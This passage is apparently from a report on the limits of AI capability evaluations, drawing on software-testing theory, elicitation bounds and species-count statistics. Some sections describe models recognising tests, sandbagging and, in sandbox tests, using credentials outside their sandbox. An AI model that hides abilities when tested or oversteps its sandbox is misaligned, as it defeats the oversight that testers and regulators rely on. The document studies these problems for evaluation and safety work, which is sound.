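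Such a trend helps evaluators decide when to retest a known capability, but it doesn't indicate which kinds of task will become possible. For example, nobody could have predicted from the length of hacking tasks that models would find mathematical weaknesses in cryptography. Models can improve gradually on average and still gain particular abilities unexpectedly, and a requirement list is made up of particular abilities.

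### Arguments that no final list exists

Even if abilities arrive gradually, the list might never end. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) lists things that people said no machine could do, including having initiative, telling right from wrong, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. Turing thought people had mostly generalised from the machines they had seen, which were built for narrow purposes and had very little memory. Today's requirement lists carry a similar risk, because evaluators base many items on what recent models can nearly do. This is a good reason to doubt that any particular list is final, but a final list could still exist.

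Turing's paper also supports a stronger argument. Given enough memory and the right program, one digital computer can do the work of any other, so we can't get a list of a computer's uses from its design. A trained model is more limited, but one that writes and runs its own programs can do much of what the computer can do.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann identified a problem with the items themselves. In *Verifiability* (1945), he argued that most concepts about the world have an "open texture". Chemists may define gold precisely, but if they found a substance that passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation, no existing rule would settle whether it was gold. More precise rules can remove vagueness in known cases, but they can't anticipate every new one. Waismann made an exception for mathematical concepts, such as those in Gödel's theorems.

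"Cyberattack" has an open texture in this sense. The wording of OpenAI's threshold doesn't settle whether discovering a mathematical weakness in an encryption algorithm counts as a strategy for a cyberattack, because its writers probably didn't consider that case. Waismann's argument applies to requirement lists, but it doesn't show that they need infinitely many items. A short list can be adequate if someone has the authority to decide new cases and testers update their tests after each decision.

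The biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, has argued that the uses of a thing can't be listed. Kauffman's usual example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012) applies the idea to evolution. The swim bladder, an organ that keeps some fish at a given depth, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. A biologist who knew everything about those lungs couldn't have listed all the functions that they and their successors would later acquire. Once the swim bladder existed, bacteria could live in it, which opened up further possibilities.

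If this is right, nobody can write the final list, because uses of a capability depend on circumstances that don't exist yet. The argument is convincing as a claim that people can't foresee every use, but less convincing as a claim that listing them is impossible in principle. A computer could print every English sentence of up to 50 words, and the description of almost any use would be somewhere among them, but it couldn't pick out the ones that work and matter. Evaluators can likewise generate any number of candidate capabilities, but they have no general method for recognising the important ones before someone tries them.

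A task may draw on any subset of a model's n component skills, and there are 2ⁿ subsets. With 30 skills there are about 1.07 billion, so a test suite that spent one minute on each would take about 2,000 years. This count leaves out the order in which the model uses its skills and how often it repeats them.

The number of skill combinations is large but finite, so testing every combination is impractical, but this doesn't rule out a complete list. Most combinations are also unimportant. A suite could test all 435 pairs among 30 skills. If a few underlying abilities explain performance across tasks, testers could skip the combinations altogether, but this idea remains untested for the most dangerous tasks.

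### Definitions that don't need a list

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining ability without listing its parts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent π by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simpler environments therefore count for more. By definition, the measure covers every ability that can affect a reward in some computable environment, including those nobody has imagined.

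Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment and there are infinitely many environments to test. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated it by running agents on a random sample of short programs, but a sample doesn't cover every environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the score also depends heavily on which programming language is used to measure K, and for that reason called the measure "entirely subjective".

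Even an exact score would be of little use to a regulator, because it would not show whether an agent has a particular dangerous capability. The measure includes every such capability, but an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a million times less. A realistic simulation of a power station's network would need many thousands of bits, so an agent's ability to break into the network would have almost no effect on its score.

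Chollet proposed a more practical criterion in December 2024, when o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test. He wrote that people will know artificial general intelligence has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Evaluators can apply this criterion without a list by continuing to invent such tasks, each of which shows that AI still lacks some capability. The ARC-AGI series works this way, and its makers followed each of the first two tests with a new one.

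Chollet's criterion is well suited to judging whether an AI has the abilities that most people share. If people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for them but hard for the AI, that is evidence that it has those abilities, but not proof, because the result depends on how hard they tried. For safety, the criterion's bigger weakness is that it covers only tasks people find easy. Almost nobody can find a flaw in a widely used encryption algorithm, so the criterion would never have led anyone to test for that ability. A model could fail the criterion because it can't play a simple game and still be very dangerous.

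Listing harms may be easier than listing skills. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, name only three extreme outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The routes to them are much more varied and can interact. They include misaligned systems acting on their own, deliberate misuse, failures within organisations and competition between developers. Google DeepMind also starts from harms. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then asks what minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them.

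A list of harms did better than a list of skills on cryptography. OpenAI's framework for regulators includes large-scale cyberattacks by any means, so a break in encryption would count if it enabled one. But testers still have to turn each harm into tests, which requires them to foresee the routes to it. Google DeepMind's method covers "main foreseeable paths", which leaves out any path its staff didn't foresee. Institutions also disagree about which harms are serious enough to list, as OpenAI's two thresholds show. Still, a disagreement over the number of deaths is easier to settle than one over every possible skill.

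A list of harms is most useful when every route to a harm must pass the same barrier. Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, and CSIS points out that AI can't supply it. A regulator can monitor fissile material without knowing every way a model might help with the other steps. A cyberattack can take place entirely online and has no comparable physical barrier, so testers still have to work out which skills could lead to one.

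## When a finite set of tests proves that something is absent

Testers may identify a skill that could lead to a cyberattack, write sound tests for it, and find that a model fails all of them. To certify the model as safe in that respect, they still need to meet the fourth of the five conditions, absence, which requires the failures to show that the model lacks the skill. Since the 1970s, software engineers have similarly argued over when they can conclude that a program has no errors because it passed its tests. In 1972, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Three years later, two other computer scientists proved that, under certain conditions, testing can show that a program has no bugs.

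### Reliable and valid criteria

A program that accepts any whole number has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers run it on a few. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart studied the rules for choosing these inputs, which they called criteria. For example, "include one negative number and one positive number" is a criterion that many different test sets meet.

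They defined two properties that a criterion can have. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes both in logical notation, and in words they are:

- A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either every test set that meets the criterion or none of them.
- A criterion is valid for a program if, whenever the program goes wrong on some input, at least one test set that meets the criterion makes it fail.

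Goodenough and Gerhart proved that if a criterion is both reliable and valid for a program, and the program passes one test set that meets it, then the program is correct on every input. Suppose the program passes such a test set, T, but is wrong on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails some test set T′ that also meets it. But because the criterion is reliable, the program can't pass T and fail T′, so it must be correct on every input.

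Suppose a program should double a number d by computing d+d, but the programmer types d×d by mistake. The program correctly returns 0 for input 0 and 4 for input 2, but it returns 9 instead of 6 for input 3. Whether a criterion for choosing tests works for this program depends on which of these inputs it allows.

| Criterion | Reliable for d×d? | Valid for d×d? |
|---|---|---|
| Test 0, 2 or both | Yes, the program passes every time | No, nothing makes it fail |
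| Test any one whole number | No, it passes on 2 and fails on 3 | Yes, 3 makes it fail |
| Test 3 | Yes, it fails every time | Yes |

The first criterion gives consistent results, but they are all misleading. The third is the one a tester wants, but only someone who already knows about the mistake can easily recognise it. If a program is wrong, a criterion is both reliable and valid only when every test set that meets it exposes the fault. So to rely on the theorem, a tester has to show beforehand that the test would expose a fault if the program had one. Bougé therefore treats testing as a special kind of proof, in which a person first proves that the criterion is good enough and a machine then runs the cases.

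Sometimes a few tests are enough to prove that a program has no errors. Suppose the code for the doubling program contains only additions and a single multiplication. The result is then a polynomial in d of degree at most 2, and so is the difference between the result and 2d. A nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2 is zero for at most two values of d, so if the program gives the right answer on any three different inputs, it gives the right answer on all of them. The faulty program is right only at 0 and 2, so testing it on any other number reveals the fault.

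*Error Propagation and Elimination in Computer Programs* (Morell and Hamlet, 1981) lists a few kinds of program for which a finite set of tests can prove that there are no errors. One is programs that compute polynomials in several variables. Another is very simple programs without nested loops, where the tester can calculate the maximum number of tests needed from the program itself. In each case, the tester knows something about the program's structure that rules out most of the ways it could be wrong.

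### Why there is no general recipe

No procedure can produce a finite, conclusive test set for every program. Given any program M, we can build a program P that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and outputs 1 if M has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. P outputs 0 for every n exactly when M runs forever. If a procedure could produce a finite set of tests that settles whether P always outputs 0, running P on those tests would show whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

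Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, credit William Howden with showing in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid in general. They write that researchers then turned from ideal criteria to practical approximations. Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982) thought testing theory was probably the most discouraging area of research on software quality, because it kept producing results like Howden's.

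The usual approximations measure how much of a program the tests exercise, such as whether they run every statement, every branch, or every path from start to finish. Morell and Hamlet show that tests can do all three and still miss a bug. Their example is a program meant to return the larger of two numbers, a and b. If a is greater than b, the program correctly returns a. Otherwise it returns −a, when it should return b. The tests (1, −1) and (−1, 1) run every statement, branch and path, and the program correctly returns 1 both times. Given 2 and 5, it returns −2 instead of 5. Benchmarks can likewise cover every category in a table and still miss a capability.

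In *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand divided a program's inputs into groups they called revealing subdomains. If the program handles either all the inputs in a group correctly or none of them, one test per group is enough. As Bougé points out, that condition is an assumption about the program, and no finite number of tests can establish it. For example, someone testing the doubling program might put all even numbers in one group and test only 2, which the program gets right, and so miss its error on 4.

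### When the program changes

Zhu and colleagues also cite Weyuker and Ostrand's result that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program passes every test set that meets it, which makes the criterion reliable. Every criterion therefore has one of the two properties automatically, and it can lose the other when someone edits the code.

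Suppose the programmer sees that input 3 gives 9 instead of 6 and carelessly changes the program from d×d to d+3, which gives the right answer for 3. The criterion "test 3" was both reliable and valid for d×d. It is not valid for d+3, because the only test set that meets it passes even though the program is wrong for every other number. Passing the same test therefore no longer guarantees that the program is correct.

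*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) turns observations like this into eight axioms for any rule used to judge, from a program's code, whether it has been adequately tested. Some are obvious, such as that an empty test set is never adequate. Less obviously, two programs that always give the same results may need different tests, and so may two programs with the same structure but different constants or operators. Adequate tests of a whole program may leave one part almost untested. For example, if a program only ever gives its sorting routine data that is already in order, testers can run the program for years without learning whether the routine can sort. Conversely, tests that are adequate for each part may be inadequate for the parts working together.

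Training a language model further produces something close to Weyuker's case of two programs with the same structure, because the new version performs the same operations in the same order with different numbers. Her axiom implies that developers can't assume the old tests are adequate for the new version, though they may be. Adrion and colleagues note that after a change to ordinary software, engineers usually need to retest only the parts the change affects. But further training can change how a model handles any task, so its developers have no obvious way to tell which parts to retest.

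Weyuker also distinguished whether a program has been adequately tested from whether it is correct. Suppose a test set counted as adequate only if the program passed it, and adding tests to an adequate set always left it adequate. Then no incorrect program could have an adequate test set, because adding an input that the program gets wrong would produce a set that is still adequate but that the program fails. "Adequately tested" would then mean the same as "correct", and testers would again need a proof. Similarly, certifying that testers have looked hard for an ability is different from certifying that the model lacks it.

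### From bugs to hidden abilities

Software testers have a specification that states what a program should do with each input. Nobody has a comparable document for a language model's abilities, and in any case the "fault" a rule-out test is meant to find is something the model can do, rather than a wrong output.

Goodenough and Gerhart's definitions still apply if an input means the whole set-up, including the prompt, the harness, any extra training and the number of attempts. The reassuring result is now that the model fails. A criterion for choosing set-ups is valid if, whenever the model has the ability, at least one permitted set-up elicits it. It is reliable if all the permitted set-ups produce the same result. GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows weren't reliable in this sense, because they depended on the scaffolding.

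Morell and Hamlet proposed that software testing aim to eliminate particular errors, a more modest goal than proving the whole program correct. A test eliminates an error if the error would have made the program's output wrong. For that to happen, the error has to change the computation, and the change has to reach the output. Suppose a program should add a number to itself, and the possible error is multiplying it by itself instead. An input of 2 can't reveal the error, because 2+2 and 2×2 are equal. With an input of 3, the error changes the result from 6 to 9, but if the program only displays whether the result is over 100, the output is the same either way.

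There are two ways a test can miss a hidden ability. The prompt may not give the model a reason or the means to use it. Or the model may use the ability but get no credit for it, as when an agent finds a way into a machine but runs out of time before submitting the answer. Both are scored as failures by the model, and only reading the record of the run can distinguish the second from real inability.

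### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The argument that evaluations can't show that an ability is absent follows from how testers measure ability. A model's ability is its highest success rate s(e) over every set-up e that anyone might use. Testers try a limited number of set-ups and report the highest rate they saw, which is a lower bound on the true maximum. Trying more set-ups can raise the reported rate but can't lower the maximum.

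Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found the best set-up for eliciting those capabilities. They call this a fundamental limit of judging models by observed behaviour, which more thorough testing won't remove.

Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless allow that evaluations could assess the risk that people will misuse an existing model, provided the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities. Testers can have advantages, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to train the model specifically on dangerous tasks. Testers lose most of these advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. They think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important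 routes to harm or drew out too little of what models could do.

This exception makes their main claim narrower than it sounds. If testers try every set-up available to a group of attackers, the highest rate they find is an upper bound on what those attackers can achieve, but not on what the model can do. That bound may be all a regulator needs if the attacker is a criminal with a subscription and a free weekend. To find one for a government's hackers, testers would have to guess at methods that are mostly secret. If the worry is a model acting on its own, the model chooses the set-up, and it may be better at using its abilities than testers are at finding them.

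### How measured ability rises after a test

Better elicitation can greatly raise a score without any change in the model. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, the model gets each step right 60% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. Its chance of finishing is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so testers who ran the task 100 times would, more often than not, see no success. Now suppose a harness detects failed steps and lets the model try each step up to three times. The chance of getting through a step rises to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, and the chance of finishing rises to about 52%.

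A harness that preserves a model's earlier reasoning keeps it from repeating mistakes, and GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in roughly this way. A model can also pick up a missing skill from instructions or examples in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might look safe in testing, then learn what it lacks while doing the task.

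Bug-hunting in ordinary software shows the same thing, except that the program is being tested and the model is part of the testing equipment. According to Help Net Security, Mozilla reported that Mythos 5.2 found vulnerabilities in Firefox at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, although earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. An unnamed security firm said that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. The older models' failure to find more bugs did not prove that the code was sound.

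While training Fable 5.2, Anthropic held back gains in some research skills that could speed up AI development, including designing better language models. It says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas, and that related abilities such as writing software as an agent are unaffected. The comparison may well be accurate for the tests Anthropic ran, but the limit is hard to assess because a model that is excellent at neighbouring tasks is the kind most likely to recover a held-back skill from good instructions or a little extra training. Its low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same score from a model that is also poor at the neighbouring tasks.

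### Zero successes in 300 attempts

If a model fails every attempt at a task, statistics can put an upper bound on its success rate, but only for that task. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of success, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 300 attempts even less often, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. For n attempts without a success, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

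A 1% bound on the success rate offers little reassurance if an attacker can try many times. The last column of this table shows the chance that a model whose true success rate equals the bound would succeed at least once in 1,000 further attempts.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% |
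| 3,000 | 0.10% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 9.5% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 4.9% |

To show that an attacker's overall chance of success is under 5%, testers need to make almost 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will. That is feasible for a short question that a computer can score, but not for a task that takes a model a day or a trial with human participants.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten tries at each of 30 tasks. If the model gets the same result every time it tries a given task, the repeats add no information, so the testers have only 30 observations and the bound is nearly 10%. A fault in the harness is worse, because if a broken tool stops every attempt at the same point, the model will fail however many attempts the testers run and whatever it can do.

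Even a perfectly run series of tests gives a bound for only one task and one set-up. The bound does not account for a better harness, and the recorded effects of better harnesses are large. The next table compares three published cases using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It shows how far a change of set-up multiplied a model's odds in each case, and what the same multiplication would do to a success rate of 1%.

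| Model and test | Weaker set-up | Stronger set-up | Odds multiplied by | 1% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 38.3% | 7 | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows (one attempt) | 5% | 71% | 47 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra at low effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 17.5% | 98.0% | 231 | 70% |

These figures are probably near the top of the range. People publish such comparisons when the difference is striking, two of the three involve puzzle games with a deliberately plain harness, and a careful tester of dangerous abilities would start with a better one. The odds also may not rise by the same factor from 1% as they do from 5%. Still, the table gives a rough idea of the margin a tester would need. To keep the success rate under 1% after a gain like GPT-4 Turbo's, the tester would need a bound of about 0.02% before the gain, which takes about 14,000 failures in a row.

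### Models that recognise tests

Goodenough and Gerhart could assume that a program treats a test input like any other input. Language models sometimes detect that a situation looks like a test, and Anthropic's newest models mention this unusually often. Anthropic counts only what the models write, so its figure is also a lower bound on how often they detect tests, since a model could do so without mentioning it.

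When a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the test criterion resembles the software testing criterion "test 0, 2 or both". Every scenario that looks like a test gives the same reassuring result, and testers haven't built the scenarios that would give a different one. Consistent scores across many test scenarios don't rule this out, because they show that the criterion is reliable, not that it is valid.

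A model's ability to recognize a test matters most when the test measures what the model tends to do. In Anthropic's tests with a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. Part of that drop could come from Mythos 5.2 being quicker to suspect a test. But Opus 5.5, which voiced suspicion less often, did almost as well at 3.3%, so a low score evidently doesn't require unusual suspicion. This is some evidence against suspicion explaining part of the drop, but it isn't conclusive because Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ in many other ways.

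A model that recognizes a capability test could more easily sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Anthropic supplements test scores by monitoring models during training, reviewing records of their use inside the company, bringing in outside testers and doing interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. Records of ordinary use are especially helpful because nobody staged those situations as tests.

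### When failure does justify a claim of absence

Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed evaluation doesn't on its own give strong evidence that a system lacks a capability. Developers who claim that a capability is absent offer more than a score. They say that they tried hard to draw it out, that they left a margin, and that the model failed at tasks much easier than the dangerous one. Whether this is enough depends on how likely the testers would have been to find the capability if the model had it.

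Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. If strong elicitation would reveal the ability nine times out of ten when it is present, a failure should lower the tester's estimate to about 9%. If elicitation would reveal it only half the time, the estimate should fall only to 33%. How much a failure counts as evidence of absence therefore depends on the testers' miss rate, which is how often they fail to find an ability the model has.

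Software engineers can estimate how often their tests miss faults by using mutation testing, which Zhu and colleagues describe as planting artificial faults in copies of a program and counting how many the tests detect. For the doubling program, one such copy replaces × with +. This copy gives the same answers as the original on 0 and 2, so those two tests don't detect the change, and the engineer knows to add another input before anyone has found the real mistake. Evaluators can do something similar by training a model to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then asking colleagues who don't have the password to bring the skill out. If the colleagues succeed with 18 models out of 20, their miss rate is around 10% for skills hidden in that way. Skills that are latent for other reasons may be easier or harder to find.

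Extra training is usually testers' strongest tool. It works when people can supply examples of the skill, such as known software vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Barnett and Thiergart object that it can't draw out an ability no human has, because nobody has examples to train on. The mathematical weaknesses that models found in cryptography in late 2026 suggest that such abilities already exist. Extra training therefore gives much stronger evidence that a model can't carry out known kinds of attack than that it can't carry out new ones.

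Getting a margin from easier tasks takes less work than running thousands of extra attempts, because a model that lacks a skill the dangerous act requires can't carry out the act. The inference works only in this direction, since a system can fail even when all its parts work. In the invented regulator's example, spreading across a network requires logging in to a second machine. If a model can't do that even when testers give it the address, the password and step-by-step instructions, they have good grounds for saying that it can't spread across a network. The instructions answer the objection that the model might learn the missing skill as it goes, because the testers have already tried to teach it.

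The argument can still fail if there is another way to cause the same harm, or if a broken harness caused the model's failure. Testers can check the harness by running a stronger model, or a person, through the same set-up. If the stronger model logs in and the weaker one doesn't, the harness didn't cause the weaker model's failure.

A margin also protects a claim about future models much less well than a claim about the model under test, because the warning signs that developers rely on could come too late. Barnett and Thiergart add that an easier ability and the dangerous one may arrive together, because a single improvement, such as a better way of eliciting abilities, raises both. Testing each model before release would still catch this where the danger is misuse, but a model that might act against its developers could become dangerous during training or internal use, before anyone runs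 the final tests.

A claim that a model lacks a skill is well founded when it is limited to that model and to a stated kind of attacker with weaker tools than the testers have, and when the model can't perform the skill's easier components even with help. Many older and smaller models meet these conditions for many dangerous acts. The claim gets harder to support as models improve, because they pass the easier tasks first. If a model can log in to a second machine, look around and copy files, but hasn't spread across a whole network in 300 attempts, its testers can't cite a failure on an easier component. They have only the 1% upper bound on its success rate, which applies to the harness they used.

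## Estimating and searching for capabilities that nobody listed

Testers can put an upper bound on a model's success rate at a task only if they have thought of the task. For capabilities missing from the requirement list, they can use the kinds of behaviour they have already seen to estimate how many they haven't, or they can try open-ended testing, exploring the system without a fixed list of tasks.

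### Counting what turned up once

The estimates go back to wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing were trying to break the Enigma cipher there and needed a probability for events that had not yet occurred in their sample. Good, a statistician, published a method from this work in 1953.

Ecologists have the same problem with species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) describes a rainforest survey in which 102 researchers collected 129,494 insects, spiders and similar animals from about half a hectare and sorted them into 6,144 species. They still couldn't assume they had found every species.

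Suppose testers run n = 1,000 exploratory sessions with a model and file each session under one kind of behaviour. They find 40 kinds, of which f₁ = 12 appear in only one session and f₂ = 6 appear in exactly two.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next session shows a new kind is

f₁/n = 12/1,000 = 1.2%.

This is because, if the sessions are interchangeable, any of them was equally likely to come last. A session that came last would have shown something new only if no other session had shown something of the same kind, which is true of 12 sessions in 1,000. The next session should show something new about as often.

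The statistician Anne Chao found a way to estimate how many kinds remain. Her formula gives a minimum:

f₁²/(2f₂) = 144/12 = 12 unseen kinds.

If all the rare kinds are equally rare and each turns up λ times on average in 1,000 sessions, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Twelve kinds seen once and six seen twice fit λ = 1, so there should also be twelve unseen kinds. If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is higher, because the rarest kinds add to the unseen total but hardly ever appear among the kinds seen once or twice.

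The testers have therefore found 40 of at least 52 kinds, or at most about 77%. Another 1,000 sessions should reveal seven or eight of the missing 12.

These estimates can be far off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of Good–Turing at about 0.61/n. For 1,000 sessions, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. For 1,000 sessions, it allows an error of 16 points either way at 95% confidence, and narrowing that to one point would take about 260,000 sessions. The error in the example is probably much smaller, but the testers can't prove that from the worst-case formulas. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) both propose alternatives to Good–Turing.

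### Software testing as a species survey

Böhme, a computer scientist, applied these formulas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to try to make it crash. He treated each input as a specimen and each path through the tested program's code as a species. He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

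| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 70 | 6,371 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 42 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | – | – | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the chance that the next input would take a new path was 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. The fuzzer was also checking for memory errors and had found none, so the chance that the next input would reveal one was no higher. Böhme offers this as a partial answer to Dijkstra, since a tester can now estimate how likely it is that bugs are absent. But the estimate applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer, and an attacker doesn't choose inputs that way.

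Chao's formula is supposed to give a minimum, yet its estimate after 12 hours was almost 1,000 paths higher than the number the fuzzer, AFL, found in a week. After 24 hours the estimate was too low. One reason is that AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations of it, so the chance of finding each path changes during the run.

Böhme then tested six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours each. For four of them, the estimated total settled to within 10% of the 100-hour estimate in under 12 hours, and the other two took 48 hours. Because the comparison was with another estimate, this mostly shows that the estimates stopped changing. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimates implied about 8,850 paths after six hours and 9,900 after 48, but the fuzzer had found 10,846 after 800 hours. Estimated coverage of OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic, fell from 93% at 48 hours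 to 89% at 100 hours, although the fuzzer found more paths in that time.

### Theorems that a model hasn't named

Li, Xin and colleagues (*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, 2025) used the same idea to estimate how much language models know but haven't mentioned. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem, and counted how often each theorem appeared. Then they estimated how many different theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as often.

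| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total, which fits its larger training set. Li, Xin and colleagues conclude from all their experiments, which also covered diseases and open-ended questions, that models typically reveal only 20% to 50% of what they know. For theorems alone, though, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total.

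The totals are implausible as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total is 85% lower than a small Llama model's, though Claude almost certainly knows more theorems. It probably kept naming the same famous ones. The method estimates how many different answers one prompt will eventually produce, and both the count and the estimate rose when the team gave clearer instructions and asked for longer lists.

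The team also extrapolated much further than they could check. They hid part of the data and predicted it well, but only up to three times the sample they had used. Ecologists usually stop at twice the sample. Böhme cites a proof that no method can reliably extrapolate beyond roughly log n times a sample of size n, or about 13 times for 600,000 answers. At 100 times the sample, with the team's usual settings, each theorem seen once adds about eight to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts about 26, and each seen three times adds about 52. Small chance differences in these counts can therefore change the estimate a lot.

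Theorems are also an easy case, because a name either matches a reference page or doesn't. The team point out that knowing a theorem's name isn't the same as understanding it, and that even proof techniques would be hard to sort and count automatically.

### When the counts mislead

Good–Turing and Chao's formula both assume that the sessions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Good testers break this assumption because they follow up on what they find. When they find that a model can write a working exploit, they try variations, and each variation counts as a kind they have already seen. This lowers f₁/n, although the testers have learned nothing about the rest of the model's behaviour.

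*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a system generates candidate discoveries, keeps the ones that pass a check and retrains on them. It shows that Good–Turing then measures only how repetitive the latest batch is. If the system keeps generating the same few candidates, the estimated chance of something new will be close to zero, however much remains undiscovered.

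The counts start again when a developer replaces the model. The distribution also changes when people use the same model differently or give it new tools. Böhme compares this problem to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. In fuzzing, the equivalent is a file that must begin with exactly the right code before the program will process it. For a language model, it might be access to a second computer. In the invented regulator's example, no number of sessions on a single machine would have shown the model spreading across a network.

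The estimate also depends on what the testers count as a kind. If they counted every session as its own kind, f₁ would equal n and the estimated chance of seeing something new would be 100%, while if they put every session into a single kind such as "answers questions", it would be zero.

For a regulator, the most serious problem is that the estimates don't distinguish harmless kinds from harmful ones. The 12 unseen kinds in the example would each turn up about once in 1,000 sessions, which is about 1,000 times a day if the system runs a million sessions a day. A kind that occurs once in ten million sessions would almost certainly be absent from the testers' sample and add nothing noticeable to their estimate, but at that rate of use it would still occur about every ten days.

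Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, used Chao's method to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had missed. They could predict the value of the next few fragments well. But the calculation failed when they tried to model the most valuable fragments directly, so they couldn't rule out a missing fragment with an unexpectedly large effect. They also limit their estimates to fragments that their own sampling process could still find.

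### Forecasting a behaviour that has a name

If testers can name the behaviour they are worried about, they can forecast how often it will occur after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers test perhaps 1,000 prompts, while people send deployed models billions a day. For each test prompt, the researchers measure the probability p that it will produce the behaviour, which can be far below 1%, instead of recording whether it did.

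They then model the worst prompt. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts is assumed to multiply −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the worst prompt produces harmful instructions. Suppose p is one in 10⁶ for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The exponent would then be 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000, which would produce the instructions 1.7% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten most dangerous test prompts and extend it.

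The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their forecasts of the worst prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. In a smaller, more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

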